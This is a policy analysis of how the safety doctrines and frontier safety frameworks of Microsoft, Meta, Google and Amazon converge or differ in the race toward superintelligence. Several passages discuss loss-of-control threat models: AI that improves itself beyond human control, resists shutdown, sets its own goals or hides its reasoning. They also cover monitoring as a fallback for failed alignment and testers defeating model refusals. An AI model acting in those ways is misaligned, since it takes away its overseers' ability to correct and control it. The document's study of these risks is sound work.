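# Convergence of Big Tech AI safety doctrines in the superintelligence race

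## Three safety doctrines and what convergence would mean

Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon each have a safety doctrine, a public account of what makes advanced AI dangerous and what the company will do about it. Until mid-2025, three doctrines were fairly easy to tell apart. Containment means keeping an AI system within limits that people set and can enforce, and being able to stop it. Its best-known advocate is Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI. Openness is the view that wide access to AI models makes AI safer and spreads its benefits, and Meta argued for it harder than any other large company. Responsible scaling means requiring stronger safeguards as an AI system reaches levels of dangerous ability fixed in advance. The AI company Anthropic published the first such policy, and Google and later Amazon adopted its form.

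Since then the doctrines have become harder to tell apart. Several company leaders have announced work on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human performance across most tasks. In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sources (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to*). All four companies now publish a safety framework, a procedure for finding and managing severe risks from their most capable models. Whether this apparent convergence is real depends on what the doctrines originally claimed.

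Much of the disagreement is about who should hold a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Whoever holds them can run the model on their own machines and alter it, for example by training away its refusals. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people use the model through a website or programming interface, where the developer can watch for misuse and cut users off.

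### Containment

Suleyman developed his doctrine before he joined Microsoft in 2024. He had co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, and was running the start-up Inflection AI when he published *The Coming Wave* with the writer Michael Bhaskar in September 2023. In the extract that Rowe (2025) reprinted in *From the Page*, he defines containment as the power to restrain a technology and, where necessary, shut it down, whether it is still in development or already in use. In Marketplace's *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), he described it as always being able to slow a technology down or stop it completely.

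Suleyman argues that almost every important technology spreads because it gets cheaper and easier to use. People then copy and adapt it in ways its makers cannot foresee, and some of the results contradict its original purpose. The makers of refrigerators, for example, did not intend to damage the ozone layer. He concludes that more powerful technologies need more containment because their unintended harms are larger, and he thinks AI and synthetic biology are powerful enough to make containment urgent.

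If technologies always spread, containment should always fail. Suleyman and Bhaskar openly accept this difficulty in *The Coming Wave*, which has a first chapter called "Containment Is Not Possible" and a much later one called "Containment Must Be Possible". In the passages that P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment* quotes, containment consists of technical, cultural, legal and political mechanisms that reinforce one another, which is more than any single company could supply. Suleyman and Bhaskar favor a "narrow path" between openness and closure, and Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman's The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* quotes warnings against both "complete openness" and "overreach on control".

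In October 2023, before Suleyman arrived, Microsoft was already describing something closer to responsible scaling, so the book should not be read as Microsoft policy. *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, from Futurum Group, quotes the company as saying it had agreed with its partner OpenAI on capability levels that would trigger a review by a joint board before a model's first release. Suleyman later brought the word "containment" to Microsoft AI in a narrower sense. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) uses it to mean securing and controlling a system, as distinct from making the system care about people.

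### Openness

Zuckerberg argued for openness in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, released with Llama 3.1, then Meta's most capable model. His argument was partly commercial. Selling access to models is not Meta's main business, so giving one away costs it less than it would cost a competitor, and a common open standard would spare Meta from depending on another company's closed platform.

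Zuckerberg's safety argument treated accidental and deliberate harm separately. He argued that open models make accidental harm easier to prevent because outsiders can inspect and test them, so more people can find their faults. On deliberate harm, his view was that if everyone has models of similar strength, governments and large institutions can use their far greater computing power to hold off smaller bad actors. He also doubted that closed models would stay closed, since a hostile state could steal the weights.

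The case depends mostly on the balance argument, which is more convincing for some dangers than for others. A defender with more computing power can perhaps find and repair software flaws faster than a small group of attackers can exploit them. It is much less clear how extra computing power would protect a population from a new pathogen in time.

Meta kept the doctrine in its first safety framework, the *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025. Meta (2025) repeated that sharing weights lets the wider community assess a model independently, and said it intended to keep releasing models openly. The framework also contains a rule for stopping development, discussed below.

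### Responsible scaling

Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy in September 2023 and credits the idea to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Version 1.0 (Anthropic, 2023) sets out a series of AI safety levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level describes a degree of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, and the safeguards the company must have in place once a model reaches it.

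A model would reach the third level, for example, if access to it substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe, which Anthropic defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would also reach that level if its overall success rate was at least 50% on a set of tasks testing for early signs that it could replicate itself without human help. Anthropic promised that before it trained such a model, its security would be strong enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights. Before Anthropic deployed the model, world-class experts would have to try to make it help cause a catastrophe and fail.

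Under any policy like this, a model can pass a threshold in the middle of training. Anthropic therefore promised tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. It aimed to make the tests trigger with a sixfold margin before the real danger level. Because that margin is larger than the gap between tests, a model that just missed triggering one test should reach the next before it reaches the danger level. If the safeguards were not ready by then, Anthropic would pause training. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

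A misuse threshold measures how much a model adds to what people can already do. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what is already possible with other available models and tools, but a company may choose a narrower baseline that leaves out other models. Suppose an amateur has a 2% chance of carrying out an attack with a search engine, 10% with a rival company's published model and 11% with the new model. The new model adds nine percentage points compared with the search engine, but only one compared with the rival's model. Anthropic chose the narrower baseline, comparing its models with sources such as search engines and textbooks. It excluded other companies' language models to avoid a race to the bottom in which each developer excuses its own model by pointing to the last one. Meta's test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. The Center for AI Policy's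 *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* objected that "uniquely" is unclear when another model might do the same.

Google adopted the approach in May 2024. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote that Google DeepMind was following "Responsible Capability Scaling" and named four areas for its thresholds: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. They also acknowledged that stronger safeguards may slow innovation and narrow access. *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* pointed out that Google's thresholds track individual capabilities, while Anthropic's levels are broader.

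Amazon followed in February 2025 with its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, which set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Amazon promised not to deploy a model that crossed a threshold until suitable safeguards were in place. Like Anthropic, it planned to test models, compare the results with thresholds and add safeguards. Amazon's promise covered deployment, whereas Anthropic had also promised to stop training.

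### Can one company hold all three?

Containment is about what must stay controllable, openness is about who gets access, and responsible scaling is about when safeguards must get stronger. These are different questions, so a company could in principle answer all of them at once.

A company could combine openness, containment and part of responsible scaling without contradiction. It could publish the weights of its small models, which is openness, after testing shows them to be well below every threshold. It could contain its large models by keeping them on its own servers, where it can withdraw access or switch them off. From responsible scaling, it could take a written rule that it will halt development of any model that passes the highest threshold without adequate safeguards.

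However, the company can never recall the small models, so it has given up the power to stop them at any stage, which Suleyman asked for. Zuckerberg's balance of power would also suffer, because it needs strong models in many hands and the company is giving away only weak ones. The doctrines are therefore compatible in their moderate versions but conflict in their strongest ones.

The real documents already overlapped before mid-2025. Anthropic's first policy has a category of "containment risks", which covers theft of the weights and a model escaping during internal use. It also allows Anthropic to release weights at the third safety level, but warns that a model might not be able to pass the required tests if its weights are released. Meta's framework is probably the closest real case to the imaginary company. Meta intends to keep releasing models, but the framework requires it to stop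 development if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk. The framework sorts models by assessed danger, without reference to size.

If Meta keeps a model closed, it may be applying a limit that its own doctrine already contained, or protecting a valuable product, rather than adopting Suleyman's view of technology. Likewise, Microsoft can publish capability thresholds without abandoning containment.

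### Four levels of convergence

Convergence means the differences between companies shrink over time. Companies can become more alike in some respects and remain different in others, so it helps to compare their aims, texts, rules and conduct separately.

| Level | What to compare | Evidence for convergence | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | What leaders call dangerous and what they want AI to be for | Leaders who used to name different chief dangers come to name the same ones | Leaders share a word such as "superintelligence" but mean different things by it |
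| Texts | The wording and parts of the safety frameworks | Frameworks come to cover the same risks with similar thresholds | A company adds or drops a whole category of risk and the others do not |
| Rules | What a framework obliges a company to do in a given case | The same test results would force the same decision at every company | One company must stop training where another need only delay release |
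| Conduct | What companies release, withhold, open or pause | Companies with comparable models make similar choices after similar findings | One company opens weights that others, with comparable models, keep closed |

Agreement at one level is weak evidence of agreement at the next, as biological weapons illustrate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, observed in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that the published thresholds are typically slight variations on a single one. That threshold is whether a model could significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. Texts written by different companies are unlikely to agree much more closely than this.

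The rules attached to such thresholds were further apart. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Amazon endorsed commitments that included not developing or deploying a model at all if safeguards could not keep its risks below the company's thresholds (AWSInsider, 2024). Amazon's February 2025 framework prohibits deploying such a model, while Meta's framework from the same month prohibits developing it further. Amazon's stated rule would therefore let the company keep developing the model when Meta would have to stop.

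Two companies with identical rules could still reach opposite decisions in good faith from the same evaluation results, because the rules leave room for judgement. Meta conceded in its framework that evaluation science cannot yet definitively measure how much a model helps an attacker, and left the final assessment to senior decision-makers.

Companies' conduct doesn't settle whether their doctrines have converged, even though acting on a doctrine demands more than stating it. Nobody can observe how a company follows a stopping rule until a model triggers it, and a company that withholds a model may have commercial reasons as well as safety reasons. Conduct is strongest as evidence when a company gives up something it clearly wanted and explains which finding led it to do so.

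### Moving closer and moving together

Companies can all change in the same direction without becoming more alike. Suppose someone scores four companies from 0 to 10 on how tightly they restrict access to their weights, and the scores are 2, 4, 6 and 8. The average gap between any two companies is about 3.3 points. If every company tightens by two points, the scores become 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the average gap stays the same. If the scores instead rise to 7, 8, 8 and 9, the companies have converged, because the average gap has fallen to one point.

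A comparison made on a single date cannot distinguish these cases because it doesn't show how the gap between companies has changed. Yes-or-no checklists have a related weakness. In August 2024, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks of three companies, only one of which, Google, is among the four considered here. A later edition by METR lists twelve companies, including all four. A checklist that records only whether a company has a framework would therefore show that the gap has closed, even if the frameworks differ widely in content.

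The policy that companies imitate can change too. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. Version 2.0 appeared in October 2024, four months before Amazon published its first framework, so a company could faithfully copy the original version after Anthropic had already replaced it.

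## What company leaders say about superintelligence and safety

Leaders' statements are the best evidence of a company's aims, because leaders choose which dangers to name and what to promise. The statements are weaker evidence of a company's rules, because leaders rarely use an essay or interview to define the test that would trigger a promise or say who would apply it, and they can drop the promise later without breaking any policy. Leaders also address customers, investors and governments, so their language can change because the business has changed, as partly happened at Microsoft.

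### Microsoft

Until late 2025, Microsoft's contract with its partner OpenAI barred it from using OpenAI's research to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) on its own. AGI, which OpenAI was aiming to build, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of work. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, only OpenAI's board could declare that AGI had arrived, and Microsoft would then risk losing access to later models.

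Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI (2025), it allows Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and requires an independent expert panel to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone has declared it, thresholds for computing power apply, set well above what leading models needed at the time. A later amendment made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on technical progress.

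Nine days after the October agreement, Suleyman announced a superintelligence team and published his essay on "humanist superintelligence". Goldman and Kahn's (2025) headline, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, linked the agreement to the announcement. Microsoft publicly adopted the goal once its contract allowed it to, so the new language doesn't by itself show that its view of safety had moved closer to other companies' views.

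In the essay, Suleyman describes superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks. He fears a system that keeps improving itself until people can no longer control it. People would have to contain such a system and align it, meaning make it care enough about humans not to harm them, and keep doing both forever. Every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part. He writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring explanation of how this could work.

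His remedy is humanist superintelligence, which would consist mostly of systems built for particular problems, with limits on how far they can act alone. His main example is medical diagnosis. A Microsoft system scored 85% on the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s case challenges, while human doctors reach about 20% at most. Such a system could be far better at diagnosis than any doctor without being able to rewrite its own training code, so its narrowness would reduce the need for containment.

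Suleyman defines superintelligence as covering all tasks, so his example of a diagnostic system does not qualify. Another of his examples, an AI companion that helps everyone learn, work and organise their lives, is not narrow. He also concedes that less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely. A company that accepts limits could then lose to one that doesn't, which is why he calls for coordination between companies and governments. He rejects the idea of a race to AGI, although Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) counted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among those with similar ambitions.

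#### The pledge to stop

Suleyman went further in an interview with Bloomberg (2025) that December. He said Microsoft would not keep developing a system with "the potential to run away from us" until it could prove the system would remain safe. He called this a novel position in the industry.

Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025), a news report on the same interview, summarised the pledge as a promise to halt work that threatened people. This leaves out Suleyman's condition that a model be proved safe. If a test left it unclear whether a model could evade its controls, development would stop under Suleyman's wording but would continue under the summary until someone showed a threat.

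Suleyman had written a month earlier that nobody knew how to guarantee the safety of a superintelligent system, so his version of the pledge, taken literally, would require Microsoft to stop at the first system that might escape human control. If "prove" means something weaker, such as passing a set of tests, the pledge is much easier to meet. He did not say which he meant, or who at Microsoft would decide.

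He did say that the risk would rise if AI could set its own goals, improve its own code or act autonomously. He expected these capabilities to start emerging within five or perhaps ten years. He asked for caution, audits, more government involvement and public declarations of how close companies were to them, but he did not say that any of these capabilities would make Microsoft stop. He also agreed that Microsoft would not release a superintelligent tool until the company was confident it could control the tool. Like the rule in Amazon's framework, that promise covers only release, so it is weaker than the promise about development. Neither promise is a binding rule unless Microsoft's safety framework contains it.

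#### From the lab to the code of conduct

In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (June 2026) announced seven new models and a "superintelligence lab", and predicted that the computing power used to train frontier models would grow a thousandfold in three years. He wrote that AI systems must remain tools, answerable to human oversight and subordinate to human goals. Microsoft was developing a specialised health model with the Mayo Clinic, which fits the idea of narrow superintelligence, but the company's flagship was a general reasoning model.

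Neither this post nor Suleyman's speech on the same day, reproduced in Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), repeats the pledge to stop. In the speech, Suleyman also used "control" in a more commercial sense. He promised developers "AI that you control on your terms", meaning that a business can adapt Microsoft's models to its own work and keep the result. A business can have that kind of control even if nobody knows how to contain a system that improves itself.

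Microsoft returned to that problem in September 2026 with Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, draft rules for how its models should behave. According to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, the code's overriding objective is that humans keep meaningful control over AI. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reported that models may not resist shutdown, expand their own goals or hide their reasoning from reviewers. A model must also fail a task rather than break a rule. For example, if an agent could finish a job only by using a password nobody had given it, it should report that it failed.

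Unlike the December pledge, which was about when the company should stop, these rules cover what a model should do. Microsoft was not yet training its models on the draft, so it is evidence only of how Microsoft wants them to behave. The company opened a six-week consultation and planned to start using a revised version in 2027.

Suleyman's warnings have also expanded. In September, Euronews' *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns* (2026) reported his warning about a "silicon species" that could rival humans. In a November post quoted in Business Today's *‘Stop AI development if…*, he wrote that digital minds could become extremely good at persuasion and deception and might harm people by competing with them for energy and computing power. He had seen no evidence that AI systems were conscious, but if consciousness began to emerge in training, he would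 call for everyone to stop developing AI until they could design it out.

This differs from his pledge of December 2025, which was about what Microsoft itself would do. He was now saying what he would ask everyone to do, which leaves open how Microsoft would act if its competitors refused. Consciousness is also hard to use as a trigger. When Microsoft published the draft code, it said that the science of AI consciousness was far from settled.

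Suleyman has also called safety and alignment "the only thing that matters". TechRadar's *Microsoft’s AI boss warns we’re ‘crossing a threshold’* noted that Microsoft was investing in making AI more capable and more widely used. His statement and that investment are consistent if Microsoft believes it can build contained systems, but the statement does not show how Microsoft would choose if safety and capability conflicted.

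### Meta

In his July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly, and that superintelligence was now in sight. He said every person should have it and use it to pursue their own goals. Others in the industry, he said, wanted to direct it centrally towards automating all valuable work and leave humanity living on "a dole of its output".

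His warning about open source took up part of one sentence. He mentioned "novel safety concerns" without naming them and gave no test for deciding which models to release. Fortune (2025) read the warning as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open approach. That was reasonable, but the letter is so vague that Meta could have released or withheld almost any model without contradicting it.

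Zuckerberg's letter of 10 August 2026, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, is much longer and more specific. It is also partly marketing. Less than three weeks earlier, Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) reported that Meta was using the same message in a paid media campaign. But the letter makes claims precise enough to compare with Suleyman's.

#### Concentrated control

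The chief danger described in the August letter is that a small number of people, companies, governments or AI systems will hold the power of superintelligence. Zuckerberg told Axios that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing. He thinks a single superintelligence could never be benevolent to everybody, because people want incompatible things and any one system would have to favour some values over others.

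His remedy is to give superintelligence to everyone, so that people and institutions check each other. He argues that one person with a superintelligent lawyer could win in court even when they were in the wrong, but that courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity, where one person with a superintelligent hacking tool could break into almost anything, but widely available tools would help everyone repair their systems.

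Zuckerberg treats biological and chemical weapons somewhat differently, acknowledging that history gives little guidance about the risk. He wants AI companies to keep reducing the risk in their models, and governments to control dangerous physical materials and approve new cures faster. If harmful cases begin to appear, he writes, "then we should adjust our strategy". Responsible scaling instead puts safeguards in place before harm occurs. Waiting for harmful cases is reasonable if the first ones are small, but the first successful use of an engineered pathogen might not be small.

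#### Self-improving AI

Zuckerberg takes loss of control seriously but reaches a very different conclusion from Suleyman. He argues that once AI systems can improve themselves, any company that refuses to give them substantial computing power for this will fall behind. He also recognizes the danger that a system might find ways to get at least a hundred times more intelligence out of each gigawatt of power, and could then outweigh everyone else's AI combined.

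With a hundredfold gain, a system running on 1% of the world's computing power would roughly match all the rest combined, since 1 × 100 is slightly more than 99. A system with 5% would outweigh the rest by about five to one.

Zuckerberg says people must direct the significant majority of intelligence towards their own goals. Companies would build enough computing power to keep up in self-improvement while committing most of their capacity to users. But if a self-improving system made a hundredfold gain that other systems didn't share, users would have most of the computing power without having most of the intelligence. The proposal therefore depends on such gains spreading quickly. Zuckerberg says in the letter that AI innovations spread between companies within months, and he suggests that several companies might reach self-improvement at around the same time. Neither would help much if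 one system pulled ahead in weeks.

He also writes that letting an AI system direct its own goals is not inherently harmful, as long as the balance of power favours people. He says companies should watch such systems carefully and adjust if they see signs of harmful behaviour. Suleyman, by contrast, lists the ability to set its own goals among the capabilities that make a system more dangerous.

#### Who controls a widely distributed AI?

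In 2024 Zuckerberg's case for openness was mainly about releasing model weights. In August 2026 the distribution he described was mostly access to a personal agent through Meta's own services, free or at the lowest possible price. Meta also planned to resume releasing "some" open models, beginning with Muse Glimmer.

The change matters for his main argument because Meta can alter or withdraw an agent that runs on its own servers but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which even Meta could not see a user's information, but this would protect users' privacy without giving them control of the model. Billions of people could therefore have access to superintelligence while a few companies kept the power to shut it off.

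Zuckerberg partly addresses this by giving Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. He says no one, including himself, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence, although he acknowledges that Meta is a founder-controlled company. Because the directors' power covers releases, it apparently would not apply to a model that Meta trained and used only internally, yet Zuckerberg says the most dangerous scenario is one in which leading companies train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

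Zuckerberg proposes that companies give the government partly trained versions of new models, along with engineers to help repair critical systems. He opposes policies that delay American releases by even a month, though he accepts that extra time may sometimes be worthwhile when American companies have a longer lead. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path would end with humans replaced and disempowered, and asked governments to bring about a pause. Aguirre and Zuckerberg both say they want to keep power in people's hands, but they disagree about whether people could direct a system much more capable than themselves simply because everyone had one.

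### Google and Amazon

Google DeepMind's April 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* divides severe risks into four kinds: people misusing AI, AI systems acting against their developers' intentions (misalignment), AI systems causing harm by mistake, and harm arising from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment.

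To prevent misuse, they would look for dangerous capabilities early, secure the model, restrict who can use those capabilities and monitor what people do with them. For misalignment, they propose two layers of protection. The developer first tries to train a model that does what it should, then adds monitoring and access controls to limit the damage if the training has failed. This second layer is a form of containment, but much narrower than the worldwide system Suleyman described in his book.

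The developer keeps control in both cases, whereas Zuckerberg warns that restricting capabilities leads towards centralisation. The risk he ranks first is closest to the paper's fourth kind, which its technical proposals mostly do not address. The paper describes how DeepMind's researchers would manage AGI, but not who Google's leaders think should direct it once it exists.

Amazon does not appear to have declared superintelligence a company goal the way Microsoft and Meta have, though its model-research group has had "AGI" in its name. By December 2026, Peter DeSantis was senior vice president of foundational AI, custom silicon and quantum computing, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent*. His role puts models and chips under one leader, and his title does not mention superintelligence, but a job title is weak evidence of Amazon's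 goals.

In an October 2026 podcast interview, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described cybersecurity as the most urgent threat and AI destroying humanity as a more exotic scenario, according to Huxiu's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. AI models can find large numbers of software flaws that people have missed. Jassy thought companies would need AI agents that could fix their software and install the fix within minutes.

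Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, AWS, wrote a blog post on AI safety the following month. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’* reports his central claim that companies earn trust by building systems that control outcomes "regardless of what's running inside them". On this view, an agent should have no more permissions than the person operating it. If a clerk can read invoices but cannot approve payments, the clerk's agent should not be able to approve them either. Garman compared an emergency shutdown to a car's emergency brake, which drivers keep as a last resort and do not rely on for everyday safety.

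This is containment applied to daily operations. It would help even if nobody could tell whether a model was aligned, because the limits do not depend on the model's intentions, though it would help less against an agent that found a flaw in the system enforcing them. Garman therefore asked developers to stress-test their controls and monitor their models continuously, and said that building responsibly might include halting production of new models. Amazon has a commercial interest in this view because it introduced Greenlight, a service that enforces rules from outside the agent's operating environment, at its December conference.

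### Which aims have drawn together

| Company | Feared outcome | Proposed remedy | Who is to hold control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AI escapes human control or becomes a rival to humanity | Limited autonomy, with containment and alignment before release | Humanity in principle; Microsoft and its customers in practice |
| Meta | A few people, institutions or AI systems hold most of the power | Wide access, competing AI systems and early access for government | Individuals direct their agents; Meta runs the service and its board approves release criteria |
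| Google | People misuse AI, or AI acts against its developers' intentions | Early testing, restricted access, alignment training and monitoring | The developer |
| Amazon | Cyberattacks and agents that exceed their authority | Limits enforced from outside the model | The organisation operating the agent |

Microsoft and Meta moved closer on what they want to build in 2025, when the leaders of both companies announced work on superintelligence within about four months of each other. They still mean somewhat different things by the word. Microsoft's Suleyman told Bloomberg that in the industry it meant a system better than all humans combined at every task, and he prefers a more limited version. Meta's Zuckerberg uses it for a personal agent that helps someone invent things, run a business or plan a child's baking.

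The leaders also agree that AI should serve people and that people should stay in control. This agreement means little, because it is hard to imagine a chief executive saying the opposite. Microsoft, Google and Amazon also all want safeguards that would still work if training failed to make a model trustworthy. That agreement is more informative, because a company could reasonably reject this priority. In the August letter, Zuckerberg puts much more weight on users and competing AI systems checking each other. But he and Jassy both expect defenders to use AI to find and repair software flaws quickly.

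The largest disagreement is about self-improvement. If a company found that its newest model could make useful changes to its own training code, Suleyman's December position implies that it should accept audits and disclosure, and stop if the system might escape human control and nobody could prove it safe. Zuckerberg's letter implies that the company should watch for harmful behaviour and continue, because stopping would let a competitor get ahead. If the company then decided not to release the model, Suleyman would probably consider this prudent, but Zuckerberg would see it as a step towards the outcome he fears most.

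Meta's position has barely moved towards those of the other companies. In 2024 Zuckerberg already argued that a balance of power would protect people from attackers who use AI, and he has since extended the argument to companies, governments and AI itself. Each company's remedy also suits what it sells. Microsoft offers businesses models they can adapt, Meta offers personal agents, and Amazon offers tools for controlling agents. Microsoft and Meta now share a declared goal, which they did not in 2024, but their leaders still disagree about who should have the most capable systems and when a company should stop building them.

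## How the four companies' safety frameworks came to share a structure

The leaders of Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon disagree about what to fear from AI and when to stop developing it, but their companies' safety frameworks set out much the same procedure for new models. The companies drew on the same few sources before any law required a framework, and three have more recently revised their frameworks to fit new laws and codes.

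### The common procedure

A company begins by modelling threats, which means working out how an AI model could contribute to a disaster. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, staff name a catastrophic outcome, describe scenarios that could lead to it and list the abilities a model would need in each one. One outcome is a cyberattack that causes mass casualties or large financial losses. In one scenario, an AI system breaks into a company with ordinary defences far more cheaply than people could. It would need to be able to move through a network without setting off alarms.

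Meta includes an outcome in its framework only if it is plausible, catastrophic, impossible today without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or beyond repair. A harm that builds up slowly can therefore fall outside the framework even if it becomes enormous. Meta leaves such harms to its other safety processes.

The companies then set capability thresholds, so that a test result leads to an action the company chose in advance. Amazon has one threshold for each kind of risk, while Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* has four levels, from low to critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has "critical capability levels" for severe harm and lower "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. Like Anthropic, Google leaves a safety margin, by setting an alert threshold slightly below each critical level.

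Evaluation often starts with a screening test that requires few resources. Microsoft uses general benchmarks for abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. It runs them during and after the first stage of training, after later training and before release, and then at least every six months. It chooses benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, because a test that every model passes could not measure improvement. A model that does well enough moves on to tests for particular dangers.

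Meta screens for cyber risk by giving a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category within ten attempts, Meta rates its cyber risk "moderate or lower". Allowing ten attempts makes the screen sensitive, because a model with only a 13% chance of solving a challenge on one attempt has about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). Meta treats a model that reaches 75% in any category as high-risk until it has taken harder tests, such as attacking a realistic network of several machines.

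Testers also try to bring out everything a model can do, because an attacker would. They may give it tools, train it further on the dangerous task or test a version that never refuses.

If the model crosses a threshold, the company adds two kinds of safeguard. Security measures make it harder to steal or alter the weights. Deployment measures, such as refusals, monitoring and checks on users, make it harder to misuse the model through the company's own service. Deployment measures do not protect against someone who has stolen the weights.

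The company then tests the model again with the safeguards in place to estimate the remaining risk. Meta gives an example of an acceptable result on a test that includes information useful for making biological weapons. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use a typical set of tricks to defeat its refusals. Meta may raise these figures where the danger is greater. For a model at a critical level, Google DeepMind also requires a "safety case", a written argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

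Senior staff then make a decision. At Microsoft, executive officers consider a recommendation based on three claims: the risk is now low or medium, the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and the company can release the model securely. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides. Amazon leaves the decision to senior leadership, and Google DeepMind leaves it to "the appropriate governance function", without naming an office. The companies' rules differ more on what must happen if the safeguards fall short.

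The last step is to report. Meta publishes a "preparedness report" with each release, and Amazon publishes its evaluation results in the model's documentation. Google aims to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated material risk to the public.

### From a nonprofit's idea to a legal duty

METR traces the idea of AI safety frameworks to its own work in 2023, when it was the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center. Anthropic credited the center, a nonprofit, when it published the first such framework. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments and companies announced at the Seoul summit, spread a form of policy that already existed. Google had published version 1.0 of its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the announcement.

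Sixteen companies initially made the Seoul commitments, including all four considered here. They agreed to assess severe risks, set thresholds at which those risks would become intolerable, explain how they would stay below the thresholds, and publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The commitments were voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them.

The Paris deadline explains why so many frameworks appeared together. Meta published its first on 3 February 2025, Google published its second the next day, and Microsoft and Amazon published theirs the same month. Microsoft traces its framework directly to the Seoul commitments. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, 2025) judged the model safe to release under commitments Amazon made at the Paris summit.

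All four companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose briefs and reports gave them a shared technical vocabulary. Google also has a reason to want competitors to adopt similar rules. Google DeepMind argues that some safeguards do little for society unless every relevant developer applies them. If two companies have equally dangerous models and only one protects its weights, thieves can still steal the other company's weights.

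#### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The Code's safety chapter is for providers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Act's duties for these providers took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later.

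Signatories must write a framework, analyse risks, decide whether those risks are acceptable, apply safeguards, and report to the EU's AI Office on their models and on serious incidents. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, change, contain or shut down an AI system. Harmful manipulation means distorting what people believe or do, on a large scale or in important decisions.

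The Code, in an extract that METR reproduces, requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Signatories therefore cannot run out of thresholds as their models improve. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the Code, and Meta refused.

#### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. All four companies easily exceed the revenue threshold, so these duties apply to any of them that has also passed the training threshold.

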